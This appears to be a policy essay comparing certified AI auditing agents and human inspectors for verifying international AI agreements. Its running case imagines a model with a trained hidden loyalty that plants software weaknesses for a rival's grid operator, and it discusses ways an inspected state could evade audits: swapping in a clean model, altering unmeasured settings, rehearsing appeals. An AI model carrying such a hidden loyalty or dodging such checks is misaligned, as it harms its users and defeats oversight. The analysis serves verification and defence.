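# Certifying AI auditing agents in place of human inspectors for checks between states

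## What would be inspected, and who or what could do it

Verification, in international agreements, means checking that each party keeps the rules it has accepted. Arms control treaties use inspectors, sensors and satellites for this. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would need something comparable, and some of its rules would require checking an AI model itself, for instance to find out whether its developer had trained it to behave in ways that its users cannot see. Human experts could do this. Another proposal is to use an AI system that both states have examined and tested beforehand, and whose findings both have agreed to accept.

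Without such checks, a state may refuse to limit its own advanced AI because it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. If it limited its AI alone, it would lose ground to them and gain little safety against some dangers. For example, if carelessly developed AI anywhere made it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, the careful state would suffer with everyone else. A developer's own account of its model would do little to reassure a rival state. The EU, the US and China already have laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers, and even there self-reporting does not replace outside verification, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

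States are unlikely to hand their models to each other for inspection, though that would be the simplest check. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them gets the capability that the developer paid for. The training data would show a rival how the developer got its results, and may contain personal or secret material. Baker and colleagues therefore look only at kinds of verification that could keep models, data and code confidential and, above all, safe from theft. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists the tradeoff between transparency and security among the field's main challenges. The inspecting side also has reason to keep its tests secret, because the other side could train the model to pass them if it saw them in advance.

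Cryptography can solve part of this problem. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the right program ran on the right data, while the other party sees only the result. These techniques keep the data secret, but the two states must still decide what the program should be, and how hard that is depends on what they want to know.

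### Measuring computation and judging a model

Much of the early work on verifying AI agreements dealt with quantities of computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting two kinds of violation: training runs that exceed a permitted number of arithmetic operations, and undeclared data centres. Some need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, others need its permission to enter, and the rest need rules about the chips.

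Questions of this kind can be answered by arithmetic once both sides trust the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the other state confirms the entries, and the two work out whether the unexplained remainder would be enough for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If confirmed entries cover 7 million of these and a forbidden run would take 3 million, the centre cannot have carried one out, because only 200,000 chip-hours remain. Honest measurements are hard to get, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to continue, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

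Baker and colleagues split verification into four parts. Two concern undeclared computing: whether the activity of known data centres is fully accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. The third is whether the declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed. The fourth is whether the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, and this is the part that may call for an auditor with judgement.

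The first three parts still matter to the fourth, since inspecting the wrong model is worthless. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches one way to connect them. Devices on a data centre's network record the traffic, and the operator commits to the records before anyone knows which of them the other side will examine. Evaluators then judge a random sample in rooms with no outside connection. Such records could identify every run of a model and the hardware it ran on, which would help show that the inspected model is the one in use.

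Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in evaluating another state's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluation effective. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a processor that hide their contents and attest which code they ran. However, they doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. On the third, they considered the science of evaluations so young in 2024 that many important properties might be impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved.

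Some properties need little judgement to check. If an agreement requires that a model score below a certain mark on a set of questions about making pathogens, a program can administer the questions and score the answers. Baker and colleagues stress that it is a separate and difficult question whether the mark corresponds to the danger that worried the negotiators. For hidden behaviour, the link between any score and the actual worry is about as weak as for any property.

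### A running case: the hidden loyalty

Suppose that state A's leading model runs on A's own servers and that hospitals, banks and ministries in state B use it over the network. The two states have agreed that neither will supply the other with a model that has a hidden loyalty, meaning a trained tendency to serve the interests of one party without disclosing it. A must now show B that its model has no hidden loyalty to A's government. In the vocabulary of verification A is the inspected state, B the inspecting state, and the model the target model. (If A published the weights, B could study its own copy at home, and there would be much less to negotiate. The case assumes that A keeps them secret.)

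Such a loyalty might affect the model's output only rarely. The model could give sound help to almost everyone but leave a weakness in the software it writes whenever its input suggests that the client operates B's electricity grid. Or its advice could favour A's position only when the user is drafting B's position for a trade negotiation. Asking the model directly about any such tendency would produce a denial.

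A has to show that a loyalty is absent, and the Oxford report lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verification. One conversation that reveals the loyalty would establish it, but even a great many innocent ones would not rule it out. If the behaviour appears on a share *p* of all inputs and B tries *n* inputs at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one input in ten million and 100,000 trials, the chance is about 1%. To reach 95%, B would need some 30 million trials, and if a secret phrase triggers the behaviour, random trials are close to useless however many B runs. An auditor therefore has to guess where a loyalty is likely to appear and look there.

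The auditor also has to interpret what it finds. A model that learned mostly from texts written in A may favour A's view of a border dispute without anyone intending it, and the auditor must distinguish this from a loyalty that someone put there deliberately. A and B will tend to read the same transcript differently, because A gains from a clean verdict whether or not it is true, while B might gain from a false accusation or from technical secrets revealed by the inspection. A also takes a risk if it declines to be inspected. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could itself count as a sign of violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation.

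### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

Baker and colleagues give three ways to run a check on a model's properties: with fixed tests, with human auditors or with AI auditors.

In a fixed test, the two states agree on the inputs and the scoring rule beforehand, and a program runs the test. Both states can read the program, and it can reveal as little as a single number. The test is a weak way to detect the hidden loyalty, because A could train the model to behave well on the agreed inputs and the program can't follow up on an odd answer.

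A human specialist who notices that the model writes slightly worse code for a power company than for a bakery can change one detail at a time until the cause is clear. But the specialist also learns a good deal about A's model and takes that knowledge home to B. Human auditors are also slow, and few people have the skill.

An AI auditor might combine the two by following leads as a person does while running inside a sealed machine that releases only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart mention in passing that a mutually trusted AI system that evaluates models could let a state verify complex properties while learning nothing else. They call this very useful but dependent on favourable developments in AI technology. The idea depends mainly on the states trusting the auditor, which is itself an AI system that someone has to have built.

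Two kinds of software could fill the role. An auditing agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own tests on a target model and reports what it finds. In the running case, it might pose as a trade official from B, then as one from a third country with the same request, compare the answers, and follow up any difference with further variations. An interpretability pipeline is automated software that reads the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, for signs of a given property. It could, for example, look for a pattern that appears whenever A's government has a stake in the reply, even if the reply itself shows no sign of this. The agent can do part of its work with the same access as ordinary users, but the pipeline needs access to the model's internals, which A guards most closely.

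Before relying on such software, each state would want to see it perform in a proficiency test, a blind trial in which an auditor examines items whose true condition only the organiser knows. The items would be models, some clean and some with a planted defect, which is a concerning behaviour the organiser trained into the model to test whether auditors find it. Certification here means a finding, accepted by both states, that one configuration of the auditor passed the agreed tests. (Nuclear arms control uses the word differently.) The configuration consists of the auditor's weights, code, instructions, tools, run settings and budget, which together determine its behaviour. If any of these changes, the certificate no longer applies to the auditor doing the inspecting.

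### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have started a dialogue on AI. It goes back to the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two governments agreed on a communication channel for AI-related incidents and on a further round in November, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The Taiwanese news site UDN dates that round to 27 November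 in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Testing is on the agenda in a modest form. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would tell each government something about how the other tests its own models, but would not give it access to those models.

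Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

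None of these accounts contains a commitment by either government to let the other inspect a model. VOA also quotes Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so an early commitment looks unlikely. Some outside proposals for the dialogue are also fairly cautious. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a 2026 opinion piece in Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what duties developers have before they release a system.

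Researchers from both countries have studied the subject in more depth than the negotiators. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other authors. It considers how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An auditor's work probably fits best under oversight, though proofs or the hardware would have to provide assurance that the auditor ran unaltered on the right model. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, and contact with public authorities and industry.

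If A and B agreed to inspection, they would still have to choose an inspector, and there are three main positions on that choice. The first is that they should certify a single AI auditor that both have examined, and let it inspect in place of people. The second is that they should certify human inspectors, who may use AI as a tool but make the judgement themselves. The third is that each state should bring its own auditor and the two should compare findings, so that a fault in one auditor does not decide the result.

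## The case for one auditor that both states have examined

Supporters of a single agreed auditor start from the problem that a human specialist remembers what she learns during an inspection, and no treaty can make her forget it. A program can run on a machine that erases its memory afterwards. If A and B have both read the program beforehand, they also know what information it will pass on.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes this argument for agreements between great powers. Earlier verification tended to rely on inspectors looking at sensitive things, such as nuclear weapons systems, and people remember what they see. Programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the task requires. All parties can then inspect the code "down to the byte" and prove that it does its job. Harack sees no way to get such guarantees about a human inspector.

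B needs to protect its tests because A could train its model to pass them, and because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both the developer and the evaluator. A program on an isolated machine could run B's tests on A's model without revealing the model to B or the tests to A.

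Harack's point about bytes fits ordinary software best. An auditing agent is mostly weights. A and B can confirm that they hold identical files, but neither can tell from the weights what the agent will do in every case, or whether they contain a hidden fault. But the program around the weights is ordinary code that controls what goes in, what comes out and what happens to the memory. So A can check for itself that its secrets will stay inside, while B has to rely on the weights for a correct verdict.

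### A model as the trusted third party

When two parties distrust each other but need a result that depends on both their secrets, they can use an intermediary they both trust or cryptography. Cryptography offers mathematical proofs, but someone must first write the task as an exact function, and larger functions need more computing resources. Nobody can write such a function to determine whether a model secretly serves A's government.

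Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable AI model take the intermediary's place. In their simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model and a question, and allow only whole numbers as input and only the words "first" and "second" as output.

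The arrangement depends on three conditions. The model must be stateless, keeping nothing from one use to the next. The parties must fix in advance what information may enter and leave, and be able to check that the right model ran with the right instructions. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. To illustrate the first two conditions, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with its blueprint, enclose it in a cage that blocks radio signals, cut its power after each use, and let it answer only with a number from 1 to 10.

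One of their examples is an audit in which a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data unsafely, and the business wants to keep its code secret. The two agree on a model and an instruction. The model reads the code and the database, and can answer only yes or no. A and B could copy this arrangement, though B can't penalise A the way a regulator can penalise a business.

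Shumailov and colleagues concede that these guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Ordinary language is often too loose to specify exactly what the model should compute, so nobody can fully prove that it computed the right thing. They also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a task with known answers, checking whether colourings of 1,000 random networks ever gave two connected points the same colour. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. It's an old and small model, and newer ones would probably do much better. They also observed that the model wrote correct code for this check more often than it did the check correctly itself. An auditing agent could therefore leave counting and comparing to short programs, which both states can read, and use its own judgement only where no program can do the job.

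### The hidden loyalty in the box

One design for this, known as the auditor in a box, uses a model with published weights so that A and B can each study a copy at home. During the inspection, the model runs on isolated hardware that neither state can look into.

A and B begin by writing a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation (program code or instructions to the agent) and the permitted output. One side drafts it and the other edits. In the running case, they would probably argue longest over what the agent should look for. If they ask it to look for "answers that favour A", it may flag a model that merely absorbed A's views in training. If they ask it to look for "deliberately trained favouritism", A can call almost any finding an accident. They can test their wording on invented models before signing. Once both have signed, neither can change the plan without the other's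 signature.

Next, the isolated machine starts, loads the agreed program and issues a signed statement of what it has loaded. A and B compare this statement with their own copies of the program, and they send their secrets only if everything matches. The secrets are encrypted so that only this machine can read them. A sends its model's weights, and B sends scenarios it has kept secret, which might include realistic details of the company that runs its electricity grid.

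The agent can now test the model. It could, for example, ask the model to write control software for a client that looks like B's grid operator, make the same request for a grid operator in a third country, and check both programs for weaknesses. A short piece of ordinary code then reduces the agent's conclusion to "loyalty found" or "no loyalty found" and discards everything else.

The output is therefore a single bit, however much the agent learned about A's model. Even weekly inspections would release only 52 bits a year, whereas the weights of a large model amount to trillions of bits. (One bit can still betray something. If B had secretly altered the agent to raise an alarm whenever A used a certain training method, B would learn that fact and A would see only a mistaken alarm.)

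Finally, the machine erases its memory and shuts down. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the isolation features of graphics chips available in early 2025 did not ensure this on their own, so operators needed cumbersome measures such as switching the power off and on.

### What attestation proves

The isolated machine in this procedure is a trusted execution environment. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the memory of any program running on it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how a trusted execution environment prevents this. The processor restricts access to the protected program's memory, or encrypts the data before they leave the processor core so that the operator sees only scrambled data.

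Attestation lets B check remotely which software the machine has loaded. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. It then signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer fused into the chip. B sends a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so that A cannot present an old report as new. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

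If all this succeeds, B knows that a genuine chip loaded one particular program, but not whether the program is any good. If the code that should reduce the output to one bit has an error that lets whole sentences through, the attestation will still confirm that this code ran. B also has to verify that the compiled program the chip measured was built from the source code its experts read. The cleanest way is for both states to compile the source themselves and get identical files, which Gloria Z notes is not yet common practice.

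Another weakness is that a fingerprint covers only what someone decided to include. Gloria Z points to a review of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized settings and launch options outside the measured software. If an auditor's number of test conversations were set in an unmeasured file, A could reduce it from 100,000 to 10, and the attested auditor would find nothing. The fingerprint would therefore have to cover the auditor's whole configuration.

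Attestation also covers only the isolated environment that issued it. The same computer can run a different model in a second environment, leaving no trace in the first. Unless something ties the inspected weights to the model in use, A could submit a clean version of its model for inspection and keep serving the disloyal one to B's hospitals.

All of this assumes that the chip is sound. A rival state has reason to doubt that, since A may have the machine in its own building and anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could forge reports. Harack considers today's technology probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China. For the most sensitive cases, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A's servers would publish cryptographic commitments to the models they run, which identify the data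 without revealing them. A would later bring the encrypted data to the neutral site, where machines would confirm that the data match the commitments and then run the agreed checks. Harack expects a complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

### What researchers have built

Several teams have built parts of the box. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the University of Cambridge that deals with the clean twin. The developer loads its encrypted model into an isolated environment, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data. The environment runs the tests and publishes a signed result bound to the fingerprints of the model, code and data. Later, when someone uses the model, another isolated environment checks that the weights have the same fingerprint and attaches a proof to each answer. A hospital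 in B could then confirm that its answers come from the model that passed inspection, as long as A serves the model from such environments.

The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's isolated processors, with 500 prompts from each of three standard test sets. Schnabl and colleagues measured these costs, counted in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes:

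| Hardware | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same type of processor without isolation | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip without isolation | $0.12 | 202 |

By these prices, isolation on a processor cost about 2.2 times as much as the same work without it, and about 48 times as much as a graphics chip. (Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times for the second comparison, but in their own table that is the ratio between the unisolated processor and the graphics chip.)

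For an inspection between states, speed would matter more than price. An exchange of 10 million tokens between an auditing agent and its target would cost $580 on the isolated processor, but one such machine would need about 63 days, compared with 14 hours on the graphics chip. A leading model would also be far larger than the prototype's. Graphics chips with isolation features already exist, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that these chips could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

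In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined used such a chip, Nvidia's H100, in a demonstration with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The demonstration focused on how two organisations might agree on a test. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, each side posted a made-up version of its secret material, and a researcher used these versions to write the test code. The real material went into the isolated environment only after both organisations had reviewed and signed the code. Once the environment had delivered the result, it shut down and deleted what remained.

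The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so writing and approving the test, even though it was trivial and everyone was on the same call. Writing and approving a test could take A and B months, because they would first have to define a hidden loyalty.

The demonstration that Harack cites as a case of running code against private data from several organisations used public data. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test set was five rows from a public collection of biology questions. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the exercise missed the central milestone, which was to protect confidential material.

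An example came in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested one of the company's Gemini models with prompts that Google could not see, while the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own prompts, and the organisation AVERI, which used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. So a government body has now tested a foreign company's model with both the questions and the weights kept secret, which is fairly close to what B would want to do. However, *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on the work with AVERI, reports that the isolated hardware was in Google's own cloud. This difference is important because evaluators who work with Google can accept its control of the hardware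 more easily than a rival state could.

The American standards agency NIST is also collaborating with OpenMined. The two will run evaluations with the same software and use the results to inform voluntary standards.

Each of these projects used test prompts fixed beforehand, and the output was mostly a score. An auditor that explained its findings in words could also disclose secrets in its explanations. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026), Duddu and He examined this risk by running three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an H100, both with isolation switched on. In one experiment, one party supplied a private document with certain words marked as sensitive, and other parties asked questions about it. When the questions were designed to extract the sensitive words, the undefended models disclosed some of them in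 57% to 100% of their answers. The isolation worked as intended but did not prevent this, because the models disclosed the secrets in their answers.

Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. This reduced the disclosures to about 1%, but it was slow. Producing an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took 8.6 and rewriting it took another 29.4. Attestation added at most 0.13% to the running time. The figures for disclosure in paraphrase were also low, but they may be too low, because Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both to filter the answers and to judge whether any secrets remained. A hint too subtle for that model would pass the filter and go uncounted. They also assumed that the chip makers were trustworthy and did not consider side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets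 from signals such as timing or power use.

A would therefore do well to insist on the one-bit output, at least for now, even though B would learn much more from a written report. None of these projects tested an auditing agent, so they give some evidence that the box can be built but very little about how well an agent would work inside it.

### False alarms and appeals

The most practical objection to the design is that the auditor will sometimes flag a clean model. Suppose it inspects 100 models, two of which have a hidden loyalty. If it catches 80% of hidden loyalties and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it would raise about five false alarms and one or two true ones. B would know that most alarms are false but not which ones, and A could not clear itself by opening its model to B, since the box exists to avoid that.

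Supporters reply that A can appeal an alarm inside the box. If the alarm is wrong, they argue, there must be some further fact that would show this, and A has every reason to produce it. A can submit more context or propose a new question whose answer would settle the matter, and the auditor considers it under instructions that both sides have signed. Neither side sees more of the other's secrets than before. Supporters say the states can accept a more sensitive auditor, which misses fewer real violations, because its mistakes can be corrected this way.

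An append-only record is meant to discourage abuse. The auditor can add entries, but nobody can delete them. The record lists each alarm, each appeal and its outcome, and when an appeal succeeds, the auditor adds a brief note on what changed. An honest developer's record would show an occasional correction, while a developer that kept submitting slightly different excuses until one worked would have many rejections on record.

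Letting the audited state request further tests could work well for clearing up simple misunderstandings. Suppose the agent raises an alarm because A's model refuses to discuss A's military bases with a user in B. A could ask the auditor to put the same question to the model on behalf of users in A and in several other countries. If the model refuses them all, the alarm was a mistake, and B learns only that A's model passed.

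The reply is weaker when the dispute is about intention. If the model favours A's view of the border, A would have to show that nobody trained it to. The best evidence would be the training data, which A may guard as closely as the weights. Even if A submitted data, the auditor could confirm only that what A chose to submit contained nothing suspicious, so an innocent state may have no evidence that would clear it. An appeal also helps little if a defect in the auditor caused the false alarm, because the same auditor decides the appeal.

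The record is also incomplete, because it shows only the attempts that A makes inside the box. If the auditor is public, A could rehearse at home and then submit one polished appeal. The record could also reveal more than the one-bit limit allows, because a model that has seen A's secrets writes the short explanations. The plan could easily fix this by replacing the explanations with a fixed list of codes.

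The false alarms that come with higher sensitivity also do more harm between states than between companies. If the auditor in the example caught 95% of loyalties but flagged 20% of clean models, it would raise about 20 false alarms for every two true ones. A company can answer a false alarm with an afternoon's work, but after each one A could face weeks in which B's ministries suspend their use of the model and politicians in B call for sanctions.

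The largest gap in the reply is what happens after an appeal fails. Companies can sue as a last resort, and a court can order the loser to comply, but A and B have no court above them. If A rejects the final verdict, B can stop using the model or leave the agreement, but it could have done that without any auditor. The procedure does help B, because A would have signed the plan and examined the auditor, so rejecting the result would be harder to justify to other states than rejecting the word of B's own inspector. But A can still claim that the auditor is defective, and nobody has the authority to decide whether it is.

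The two states could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that a failed appeal releases the conversation that set off the alarm. B would have to reveal one of its test scenarios, and A a few pages of its model's output. In the running case, anyone in B with ordinary access to the model could then repeat the conversation and see whether the grid operator's software again contains a weakness. If A had altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match. Other states could judge the finding for themselves without trusting the auditor. A finding by an interpretability pipeline would be harder to settle this way, because nobody without access to A's weights could repeat it.

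## The case for certifying human inspectors and treating AI as their instrument

When the sealed auditor reports that A's model has no hidden loyalty, nobody in B has seen the evidence. B's government could tell its hospitals and parliament only that a program had found none. If B sent its own specialists, it could say that they had examined the model and were satisfied, and parliament could call them in to explain why. The specialists would still use AI, perhaps even the same auditing agent, but only as a tool. They would decide what to look for and sign the conclusion.

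### What people add to an inspection

A and B sign the auditor's plan before the inspection starts, so the plan can cover only what someone thought of in advance. A human specialist looking for a loyalty to A's government may notice that the model is also lenient toward one of A's arms manufacturers, although the plan never mentioned companies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, lists four uses for such specialists. They can fill in while automated tests are being developed, judge a case as a whole where the tests are narrow, look for gaps in the test results, and take over when a test signals a problem or the inspecting state raises a challenge.

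An auditing agent can also follow leads, so it is at less of a disadvantage here than a fixed test. But some evidence suggests that AI is still poor at deciding what is worth testing. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The tasks concerned AI research rather than inspection, and models may well improve soon, but for now the result is a reason to let people decide what to test.

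Human inspectors can also question A's staff. This would help most in disputes about intention, where the sealed auditor is weakest, because the engineers who trained the model know what they meant it to do. Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programmes as separate layers of verification. Interviewees can agree on a lie but may struggle to tell it convincingly. The two states can protect secrets by agreeing on what the questions may cover.

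Large models have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a violator could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group, and training a loyalty into a finished model might take only a handful of people. Baker and colleagues also expect questioning staff to become less effective if AI takes over more of the development work, because there would be fewer staff to question.

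Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American security policy publication, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. An auditor that catches 80% of hidden loyalties would leave B with the same kind of decision. B's politicians would make it with or without a human inspector, but a human inspector can explain to them where the doubt lies, and they can hold her responsible if she is wrong.

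### How states have inspected each other

Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined how common such arrangements are, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

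Treaties arrange inspections in three ways. The states can inspect each other, as they did at Votkinsk, create a new organisation with its own inspectors, or delegate the work to an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties use party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4%. With many parties, hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

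An auditor that A and B had certified together would belong to neither of them, like an institutional inspector, and pairs of states have rarely chosen that kind. This is only weak evidence that B should send its own people. The figures show what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked best. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name were all between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the habits of one pair may account for much of the pattern. These governments also didn't have the option of an inspector whose memory they could erase.

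One proposal for a multilateral AI treaty would create a new organisation modelled on the one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its main layer would be continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, plus data that companies volunteer. In the second layer, inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a state asked. In the third, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful protector. A hidden loyalty would leave no trace in power or export data, so in the running case detection would depend entirely on the visits.

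Staffing the visits would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also limits tenure to seven years and already loses expertise as a result. Its 1997 inspection rules still largely apply, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so people inspecting AI would have to keep relearning their job.

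### What inspectors remember

The main objection to human inspectors is still that they remember secrets, so the alertness that makes them valuable to B also gives A reason to fear them. According to the Oxford report, this problem is small when inspectors only check buildings and hardware, since a person walking through a data centre sees little beyond the layout, the equipment and the cables. The problem is much greater when they read the model's training data or study its internals.

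One remedy is to restrict the results the inspector receives during the inspection. Baker and colleagues describe options ranging from a single yes or no to unlimited intermediate results, with fixed allowances in between. Suppose B's specialist chooses the tests from outside the sealed machine, which returns one of 16 agreed codes after each test, such as "weakness found in grid software". Each code carries 4 bits, so 200 tests would release 800 bits, or 100 bytes. That is tiny compared with a model but enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key, so A would need to know that the tests could not extract such a secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed program could enforce limits, for instance by letting the tests run the model but not read individual weights.

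This remedy stops the specialist from reading the conversations. She can still choose her next test based on a code, but she would miss the odd comment in the software that hints at who the weakness is for. A longer list of codes would help a little, but only with things A and B had thought of beforehand.

The other remedy is to let the inspector read the material and then control where she goes. Microsoft and Huawei have set mild precedents by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. For the most sensitive cases, the Oxford report describes a neutral data centre where specialists see only what the inspected state has approved. They send out each judgement as a single bit, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far outside the building. Afterwards they might be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company. In the extreme case, volunteers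 would live and work for years in places without outside connections. The Oxford report describes this as unworkable in most situations and suitable only for disputes that no automated test can settle and that might otherwise end the agreement.

Even the employment ban would hurt B, because B would probably have recruited its best specialists from its own government or AI industry, and they could not return to those jobs. Full isolation would be a much greater burden. If five specialists each spent two years in isolation on a senior AI engineer's salary, one inspection would cost $5 million to $30 million in pay. Governments could afford that, but they would struggle to find volunteers. With four inspections a year, 40 leading experts would be in isolation at any time. The Oxford report suggests having specialists see the most sensitive material first and then do less sensitive work, which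 would at least keep them useful. B's parliament also could not ask a specialist to explain her verdict until she came out, so B would lose much of the benefit of having sent a person.

### People choose the questions and software runs the checks

Many authors therefore give people and software different jobs. In the proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, monitoring runs continuously and people follow up on anomalies. The essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical joint secretariat that compares automatically generated records and asks for access when they suggest a violation. The Oxford report notes that the world has millions of AI chips, far too many for people to inspect often. It proposes that inspectors check the hardware at the outset, recheck parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and make random visits. According to the report, people probably would not learn more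 than their tools from very large objects such as training data sets, but they could add something on shorter ones, such as a plan for how a model will run.

In the running case, specialists from both states would first check and seal the machines. B's specialists would write the scenarios at home, and the certified agent would run them against A's model. Every six months the specialists would return to check the seals and bring new scenarios. If the agent raised an alarm, one or two specialists would enter the neutral facility and read the conversations that triggered it.

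This would also let A appeal to someone other than the auditor that raised the alarm, and people would see A's secrets much less often. In the earlier example with 5% false alarms, about seven inspections in 100 would end in an alarm, so the other 93 would not need anyone in isolation.

The weakness is that if the agent misses a loyalty in one of those 93 inspections, it raises no alarm, and nobody who might have noticed the loyalty is called in. B would therefore want its specialists to read a random sample of the clean cases too, and A would give up some secrecy with each case they read.

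### Evaluators inside AI companies

American AI companies began trying a domestic version of human inspection in autumn 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic said these evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

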